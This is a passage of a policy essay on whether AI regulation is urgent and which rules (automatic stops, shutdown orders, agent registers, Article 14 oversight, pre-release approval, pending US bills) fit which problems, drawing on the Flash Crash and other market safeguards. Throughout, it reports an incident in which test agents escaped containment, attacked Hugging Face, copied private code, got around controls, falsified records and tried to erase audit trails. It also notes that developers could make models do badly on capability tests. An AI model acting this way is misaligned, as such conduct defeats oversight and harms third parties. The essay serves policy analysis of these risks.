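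Forecasts about the technology itself seem to suggest there is more time. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, said 2047.

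The definition is demanding because an AGI would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. A system that outperformed nearly every programmer and biologist but was a mediocre judge wouldn't count, although it could be extremely dangerous.

A median of 2050 also leaves a good deal of probability for earlier dates. Multiplying 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though medians of different people's answers don't combine exactly. In another report from 2026, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

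A more basic problem with this objection is that some dangers do not depend on customers adopting AI. Anthropic already uses Claude for a good part of its own research, which it can do without the agreement of a reluctant bank. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. Slow adoption gives governments time to prepare for changes in employment, because those depend on what ordinary firms do. It gives much less protection against accidents inside the laboratories or against criminals, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the case of misuse.

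### Rules that misfire

Someone could accept all six premises and still fear that hurried rules would do more harm than good. Such a critic disputes the additional assumption that the rules would reduce the danger.

A review of *AI as Normal Technology* in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, draws out the paper's argument that rules written now for superintelligence will miss their target, even if superintelligence does arrive one day. Its example is the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The review also notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

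The United States has made this kind of mistake before. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the 1990s the government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would hide their messages. It also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. If the rules had lasted, they would have weakened the security they were meant to protect.

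Hurried rules can also favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. The best evidence comes from the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside firms that supplied their technology, such as tools for advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising.

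*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a more lasting loss, with about a third of the apps in Google's store disappearing and the number of new ones falling by half. A full account would weigh this loss against the privacy that users gained. Both studies concern a law that applied to almost every business with European customers, so they are weaker evidence about rules for a handful of frontier developers.

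Critics of Amodei's proposal to slow AI development raise the same suspicion. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that the investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving because slower development helps the companies already ahead. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March, said that companies with dangerous models should stop developing them and not ask for special treatment.

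Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that AI companies don't simply stop because a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI says in its safety framework that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A rule that binds every company removes this problem, at least within one country. So if a company would benefit from a rule, that is a reason to read the draft carefully, but it doesn't make the rule wrong.

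A pause could also delay new medicines and other benefits. Rodriguez replies that people could go on using today's models, which they have barely begun to explore. The slow adoption figures support her. If most firms haven't yet found a use for current models, they would lose little in the short run by waiting for better ones, but scientists who already use the newest models would lose more.

The Trump administration's main objection is competition from China. Trump has warned against giving up the American lead in AI, and Thornhill, in *Going faster will only slow AI down*, quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Chinese models are only a few months behind the leading American ones, according to Mint, so the United States might well lose its lead if it alone paused for long. A duty to report accidents would have almost no effect on that lead.

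The administration doesn't put the lead above every other goal, either. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* reports that in December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, although it still bars the most advanced ones. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that managing risk is part of competing. If damaging AI incidents become regular, a country also needs to be able to withstand them.

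Doing nothing can also lead to bad rules. Thornhill worries that if a disaster happened without safeguards in place, the public would be furious and regulators would overreact. Legislators who want to avoid hasty rules therefore have some reason to write modest ones while things are calm.

### Existing law and the 10% bus

Huang told CBS News that existing laws on liability for defective products and unauthorised entry are sufficient. In his interview with Klein, published on 23 September 2026, his advice to companies that can't control their models was "Don't ship the product" (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). If they can't even contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a similar position and has called the Hugging Face incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management.

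Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI laboratories, regards containment and alignment as engineering problems. He told Klein that Nvidia spends about 80% of its effort on verifying its designs and 20% on creating them, while most AI laboratories put 80% into making models more capable. He expects the laboratories to reverse that ratio and supports outside safety auditors, which is a tougher position than it may sound coming from their supplier. But he opposes new regulation, and he didn't explain who would make a reluctant company admit the auditors.

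In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal scholar Steven Shavell worked out when liability is enough without regulation. Liability works well if companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, as AI developers do, but badly if the harm could exceed what a company can pay or the company is likely to escape a lawsuit. Both problems apply to AI, since no company could pay for a pandemic, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that existing law has some force, but the state filed it on 16 November, four months after the July attack.

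Huang was harshest about Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20% (Fortune, 2026). Huang said the number is "not grounded on science" (quoted in Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026). He also recalled Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, who are still in demand. Huang has a point about the number, since Hinton himself told CNN in August that such estimates amount to a "wild guess".

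Narayanan and Kapoor made the same criticism more carefully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid from the laws of physics. Forecasters have no past extinctions by AI to count and no theory from which to calculate the chance of one, so they have to rely on personal judgement. Nobody can check whether experts are good at judging events this rare.

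But Huang's forecast has no better basis than Hinton's. He told CBS News that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, which is a much more confident claim.

In an interview with *The Guardian*, reported by the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He said the risk is serious even if nobody knows exactly how serious, though he wasn't predicting a particular event. He added that people would get no second chance if AI took control.

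The bus comparison works as a reply to the demand for scientific proof, since sensible passengers don't wait for a study. It is less helpful for deciding what to do next, because a passenger can take another bus at little cost, whereas giving up AI, or delaying it for years, would be expensive. Whether the exact risk matters depends on the rule being considered. The table uses invented numbers and values a catastrophe at €100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output.

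| Rule | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Benefit if the risk is 10% | Benefit if the risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report accidents | €0.1 billion | 1% | €100 billion | €1 billion |
| Pause of 18 months | €500 billion | 10% | €1,000 billion | €10 billion |

The reporting duty is worth its cost even if Hinton's estimate is a hundred times too high. The long pause is worth its cost if he is right, but would cost far more than it is worth if his estimate is that far off. Huang's criticism of the estimate is therefore a serious objection to a long pause, but it hardly weakens the case for cheap precautions.

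### Which objections defeat urgency

Only LeCun's objection and the one from slow adoption imply that there is plenty of time, so only they could defeat the case for urgency altogether. Neither does, because the attack on Hugging Face shows that serious dangers can arise without human-level AI or widespread use. Both objections do weaken the case for rushing through laws on mass unemployment or on machines far more capable than today's.

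The other four arguments narrow what legislators should regulate. The calculator objection limits regulation to systems that can act, regardless of their speed or knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor would shift much of the urgent work from AI companies to hospitals and other likely victims. The record of rules that didn't work as intended weighs most heavily against measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. Under Huang's argument for relying on existing law, new rules are needed mainly where a company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

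The objections also weaken one another. Falling behind China would matter less if today's AI lacks the abilities that matter, and a pause would harm firms less if most of them barely use AI. Several critics also accept some outside checking. Huang supports independent safety auditors, and Kapoor and Narayanan list audits and transparency among their points of agreement with people who fear AI far more than they do.

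## Which rules would answer which problem

Software took over much of share trading long before AI agents existed, so regulators have already had to control machines that act faster than people. Their record is the best available guide to rules for fast agents, though it is less useful for dealing with the pace of AI development.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced this fall, known as the Flash Crash, to a single large sale. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A futures contract is an agreement to trade at a set price on a later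 date. The company had set the program to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. These resales raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

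At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped futures trading for five seconds because the waiting orders would have moved the price too far. More buyers appeared during the pause, and prices steadied and then rose. The pause interrupted the selling even though it was too short for a person to find out what was wrong.

Individual shares, which trade on other exchanges, kept falling. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved oddly, and these separate pauses removed buyers when sellers most needed them. Some shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those of moments before.

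People still dispute the cause of the crash. The joint report on those few minutes of trading took almost five months to produce, and it doesn't mention the trader Navinder Sarao. In 2015 US authorities charged him with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year.

Much smaller crashes are common. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology beyond Human Response Time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched five years of American share prices for moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, made up of at least ten steps in the same direction. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to recognise that her king is in trouble. Prices usually recovered, and few investors can have noticed. Most events too fast for people to react to do little harm, so regulators needed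 to catch the few harmful ones.

### Circuit breakers, price bands and order checks

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move by a set percentage. American exchanges introduced one for the whole market in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. In 2010 its lowest threshold was a 10% fall, so the Flash Crash didn't trigger it. Regulators then lowered the threshold and added other rules.

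| Rule | In force from | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | 1988, stricter since 2013 | Halts all trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 7% or 13%, and for the day after 20% |
| Single-share pause | June 2010 to 2013 | Halted one share for five minutes after a 10% move within five minutes |
| Market access rule (15c3-5) | July 2011 | Makes brokers check every order against preset limits before it reaches an exchange |
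| Price bands | April 2013 | Block trades too far from the recent average price, and pause the share if it stays at the limit for 15 seconds |

The SEC approved the first single-share pauses five weeks after the crash. It could act that fast because it already had authority over the exchanges and introduced the pauses as a trial. The market access rule took about 18 months from proposal to compliance.

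That rule was in force during Knight Capital's disastrous 45 minutes of trading in August 2012. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had left new code off one of eight servers, and that server ran an obsolete program. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. While searching for the fault, staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers. The rule required automatic limits, but the SEC didn't find out that Knight's were ineffective until after the firm had lost the money.

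Automatic stops can also cause trouble when they work as designed. SEC staff found that on 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the price bands halted trading 1,278 times in 471 American shares and funds. Most of the halts hit exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with its basket, but with many shares halted or not yet trading, they couldn't tell what the baskets were worth. One fund that held the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts briefly lost more than 40%, although the index was down only about 5%. Exchanges later changed their procedures for restarting trading after a halt.

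China's regulator abandoned its stock market circuit breaker in January 2016 after four trading days. The rule closed the market for the day after a 7% fall, which happened twice in the first week. Investors who feared being locked in apparently rushed to sell before the market closed. Although the rule was bad, the regulator could withdraw it overnight.

### Why agents are harder to halt than trades

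An exchange can cancel a trade because both sides have accounts with known firms and the goods are entries in a computer, but nobody can undo the copying of private code from Hugging Face.

Prices are also easy to measure. Everyone agrees when a share has fallen 10%, but no single number distinguishes an AI agent's useful work from an attack. Share orders pass through a small number of exchanges, where a regulator can set a limit for everyone, while agents can act through any website that gives them access.

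A company can still track some things its agents do, such as how much money they spend, how many files they delete and which computers they contact. A limit is easiest to set when the right number is zero. OpenAI had meant its test agents to have no access to the internet and no contact with one another, so a single outside connection or shared message was a clear violation. If either had triggered an automatic stop, the company would have had its five-second pause in May. For an agent that books travel and has to visit hundreds of websites, it would be much harder to set a limit that stops attacks without also stopping bookings.

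The halts of August 2015 suggest another difficulty with stopping agents. If a company stops its payment agents but leaves its ordering agents running, it will keep placing orders without paying for them. Any rule for stopping agents therefore needs a plan for the work that depends on them and for restarting them.

### Speed: stops set in advance

An AI version of the market access rule would make companies set limits before they start a group of agents. A separate system that the agents can't alter would check their actions and stop the whole group if any agent crossed a limit. Inspectors could test the stop by crossing a limit on purpose, which would have revealed that Knight's stop was disconnected.

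Legislators have so far shown more interest in a shutdown switch that people would operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would make companies keep the ability to shut down their largest systems. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

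The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, but as written it would probably not have covered that attack. It applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI's model was unreleased. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. Even if the bill had applied, its 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI report an attack of 11 July as late as 26 July, long after the attack ended.

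A shutdown order is more useful against a danger that lasts for weeks, such as a released model that criminals have learned to misuse. It works only where a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can't shut down copies run by people who have downloaded the model's weights.

California may go further. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations on 18 November that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified shutdown plans. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that the companies' own models must not be able to tamper with the shutdown mechanism. That requirement is sensible because agents at OpenAI got around several of the controls on them.

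### Communication: registers, logs and limits

A supervisor can't control what agents pass on to one another without knowing which agents exist. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. An agent stops on that date unless someone renews it. They cite a survey, funded by a vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, but they advise readers to treat it as rough.

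They also want the system that watches an agent to keep the log, never the agent itself, just as traders don't settle their own trades. This would help against falsified records like those METR found at OpenAI, as long as the agents couldn't break into the watching system too.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress announced in September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists it among the bills still in preparation. Guidelines are quicker to write than binding rules, but a careless company can ignore them.

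Complete records can take a long time to build. After the Flash Crash, the SEC decided in 2012 that it needed one database covering every share order in the country, but brokers didn't begin reporting to it until 2020. A rule requiring each company to keep its own agents' messages in a standard form would be much quicker to introduce, though investigators would have to combine the records after an incident involving several companies.

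Logs are only useful if somebody can read them. If developers start letting agents exchange caches instead of text, legislators could require a readable copy of every message. Producing the copy would use up some of the time saved, so companies would probably resist. Such a rule would be easier to pass now, while agents still write to one another in ordinary language, than after companies have built products that depend on another format.

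Direct limits on communication are a stronger remedy. A developer could keep groups of agents apart unless their task requires contact, and could give new weights to a small share of instances first, so that a fault doesn't reach all of them at once. Both limits would reduce some of the advantage that makes groups of agents useful.

Unwelcome messages between agents can serve as a warning if somebody has to report them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents including a model's attempts to evade oversight, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. If OpenAI's alert of 27 June had counted as such an attempt, the report would have been due on 4 July, a week before the attack. But the staff on call might not have recognised that the alert should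 be reported.

### Article 14 and its critics

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override that output, and stop the system with a button or similar control. They must also stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. If a system identifies someone from camera footage, two competent people generally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires employers to give overseers the training and authority they need. These duties start to apply in December 2027.

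Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on whether a company intends it for a sensitive area, such as education or the courts. An agent that pays suppliers might fall outside every high-risk category, however much money it could lose. They also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which fits poorly with agents that adapt and use new tools. The Act exempts most research and testing done before a product reaches the market, so Article 14 probably would not have applied to OpenAI's tests.

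Other critics doubt that legislators can create good human oversight by requiring it. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argues that such policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because agencies can always point to a person overseeing them. He wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

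Article 14 describes most of what a good overseer needs, and it explicitly warns about overreliance, which is unusual in a law. But it sets no minimum for how many mistakes the overseer has to catch. A regulator could fill this gap by having companies plant errors and report the share their overseers find. An approval process would then count as oversight if it caught 95% of the planted errors, but not if it caught 20%.

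A clerk who approves payments can't do much about a laboratory that trains a dangerous model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose dealing with such laboratories by placing a supervisor inside each frontier developer, modeled on bank supervision. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees, but they will have no power to stop anything. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for its pay, and it can escalate from a question to a warning to an order. The AI supervisor could halt a short list of activities, such as a training run above a set size or agents working outside a sealed environment.

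Bank supervision can fail too. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that Switzerland's supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but never used its strongest power. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. OpenAI's staff also could have stopped their test in June. It is easier to give people the power to stop something than to ensure they will use it when the evidence is still unclear and stopping costs money.

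### Pace of development: two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish two numbers for every new generation of model. "Time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents it decided in advance.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and a review takes three, so the reviewers can keep up. If the company speeds up to a model every two months, it finishes six in a year while the reviewers finish four, leaving two unchecked. A second team of reviewers could clear the backlog, but each review would still end a month after the next model was ready.

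Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unfinished work "review debt". They intend the numbers as a warning, not as proof that a model is safe whenever checking takes less time than building, since the length of a review doesn't show how good it was. Each developer would also announce in advance what it must do before the next big step, such as resolve every serious incident with the previous model.

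A company could publish both numbers without waiting for a law. It could also cheat by starting the first clock late or by defining the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an outside supervisor to take over the timing eventually. Publication alone wouldn't slow anyone down, but it would give legislators evidence that they now have to piece together from occasional outside assessments.

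Other proposals would limit the pace directly. On 30 November, Amodei suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. If the company in the example could not work on the next model at all during a 60-day wait, it would be back to one model every four months. In practice, its researchers would keep working with the previous model, so the wait would slow them less. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

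California's recommendations include a power to cap AI's work on its own successors. Wiblin explains that the state would limit how much computing power a company may devote to that work. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but inspectors would have to distinguish a model designing its successor from one fixing bugs for the engineers designing it, and the same chips can do both in the same hour.

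Some AI safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. WLRN reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which their summary defines as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". That definition would be hard to apply to models with abilities as uneven as today's. A court would have to decide whether a model that solves open mathematical problems but miscounts coffee mugs matches human performance.

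### Approval before release

Hinton wants an independent authority to vet models before release, much as regulators vet medicines. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States, and the next year Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could start selling after 60 days unless the government objected. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe, Congress began requiring companies to wait for approval and to prove that a new drug works.

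The default matters a great deal if the agency is short of staff. An overworked agency lets dangerous products through under the 1938 rule and holds up useful ones under the 1962 rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise argues that testing AI before release is limited by the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to test, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

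If five developers each release a model every two months, the agency would have 30 safety reviews to do a year. If each review took 11 weeks, as METR's study of Anthropic's progress did, one team could do fewer than five a year, so by this rough calculation the agency would need at least seven teams. Money wouldn't be an obstacle to hiring that many, but the agency might struggle to find enough people who know the subject and would rather work for the government than for Anthropic or OpenAI.

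Medicines are also easier to test than AI models. A drug has a fixed composition and a stated purpose, so a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. A model has no single purpose, and what it can do changes with the tools and instructions people give it later.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so approval before release would have come too late. Drug regulation also addresses this problem. American companies must file their plans before they first give a new drug to people, and usually wait 30 days in case the government objects. The equivalent for AI would be a check before a developer lets a new model use tools inside the company, because that is when the risk begins for systems that can act.

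Legislators have proposed several kinds of control on the release of AI models. One is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, which would make developers submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department could change the threshold only with Congress's consent. If training efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a developer could match the capability of a model trained at the threshold two years later with a ninth of the computation, about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and would not have to submit the new model.

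Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress and would have to renew it every ten years. Ten years is a long time between examinations in this industry, though high-risk systems would also need individual approval. The proposal also covers union rights and the ownership of search engines, so opponents have many reasons unrelated to safety to vote against it.

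### The law in December 2026

The EU has the strongest powers now in force over frontier developers. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry has too much say in such codes and that governments struggle to pay for the necessary experts.

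In the United States, binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary by a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions of a critical incident cover actual harm, such as death or lost property, as well as models that deceive their developers to evade control. The Hugging Face agents didn't physically hurt anyone, but their attempts to erase audit trails might qualify as deception.

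California's new recommendations are not yet law. Wiblin, who argues that limits on self-improving AI have to be in place within nine months, thinks the state can act sooner than Congress. An urgency law, which takes effect at once, needs a two-thirds vote in each house of the state legislature, and Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both. Companies could still challenge such a law in court.

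The federal government relies on the voluntary White House accord of September. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, AP reports. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). No law could have been passed that quickly, but a company can miss the deadline without breaking the law.

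Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would replace this arrangement. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to medicine regulation, because developers would need a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is the easiest of the three to comply with and probably the least protective.

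Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, so the Act could cover a test like OpenAI's, which a check only at release would miss. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. CAISI could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing models, and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

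A limit on growth in capabilities needs an agreed way to measure them. Regulators could use an index such as Epoch AI's, but developers would have a reason to do badly on its tests, and a model can become much better at one dangerous skill while its average score hardly changes. The draft also allows a limit on inputs such as computing power, which is easier to check but less precise. It seems most workable to combine the two by limiting computing power and tightening those limits when capability tests give reason to.

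The draft's main weakness is its timetable. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the Act in March 2027, those measures would apply from September 2028. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. The embedded evaluators could presumably start earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised outsiders similar access. The dates could also still change, since one sponsor, Don Beyer, invited further comments on the text in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

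Anthropic has circulated a much narrower draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if it could foresee very serious harm in the near future, meaning more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. Requiring a court order protects companies from an official who abuses the power, but the judge would have to rule quickly to stop agents like those that took over much of another company's system in 13 hours. The draft would also override some state laws.

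Congress may pass none of these. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so with 259 and 56 seats Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. One Republican, Celeste Maloy, sponsors the SAFE AI Act. A duty to report incidents has a better chance, since a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill that would create it, and even Anthropic's draft includes such a duty.

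The table matches the main rules to the problems they address. "At once" means a company can adopt the measure without waiting for a law.

| Problem | Rule | Earliest effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents act faster than staff can respond | Automatic limits and stops set in advance | At once | Work only for actions someone foresaw and can measure |
| A dangerous model keeps running | Shutdown orders (AI Kill Switch Act) | Rules due 90 days after enactment | Exempts incidents during structured tests |
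| Agents pass on discoveries unnoticed | Agent register and independent logs | At once | Agents may tamper with records, and someone has to read them |
| Overseers approve without checking | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | December 2027 | Misses many agents and sets no minimum catch rate |
| Warning signs stay inside the company | Incident reports (California, New York) | In force in California, January 2027 in New York | Definitions centre on harm that has already happened |
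| Companies judge their own safety | External auditors (White House accord, Illinois) | 31 December 2026 under the accord, 2028 in Illinois | The accord is voluntary |
| A general-purpose model poses serious risks | EU powers to test, restrict or withdraw it | In force since August 2026 | Shortage of expert staff |
| Development outpaces checking | Published "time to build" and "time to check" | At once | Companies can manipulate the clocks |
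| AI speeds up its own development | Bounds on growth or inputs (SAFE AI Act) | 18 months after enactment | No agreed measure of capability |
| Unsafe models reach the public | Licence before release (MONITOR Act) | After enactment | Comes too late for accidents during internal testing |
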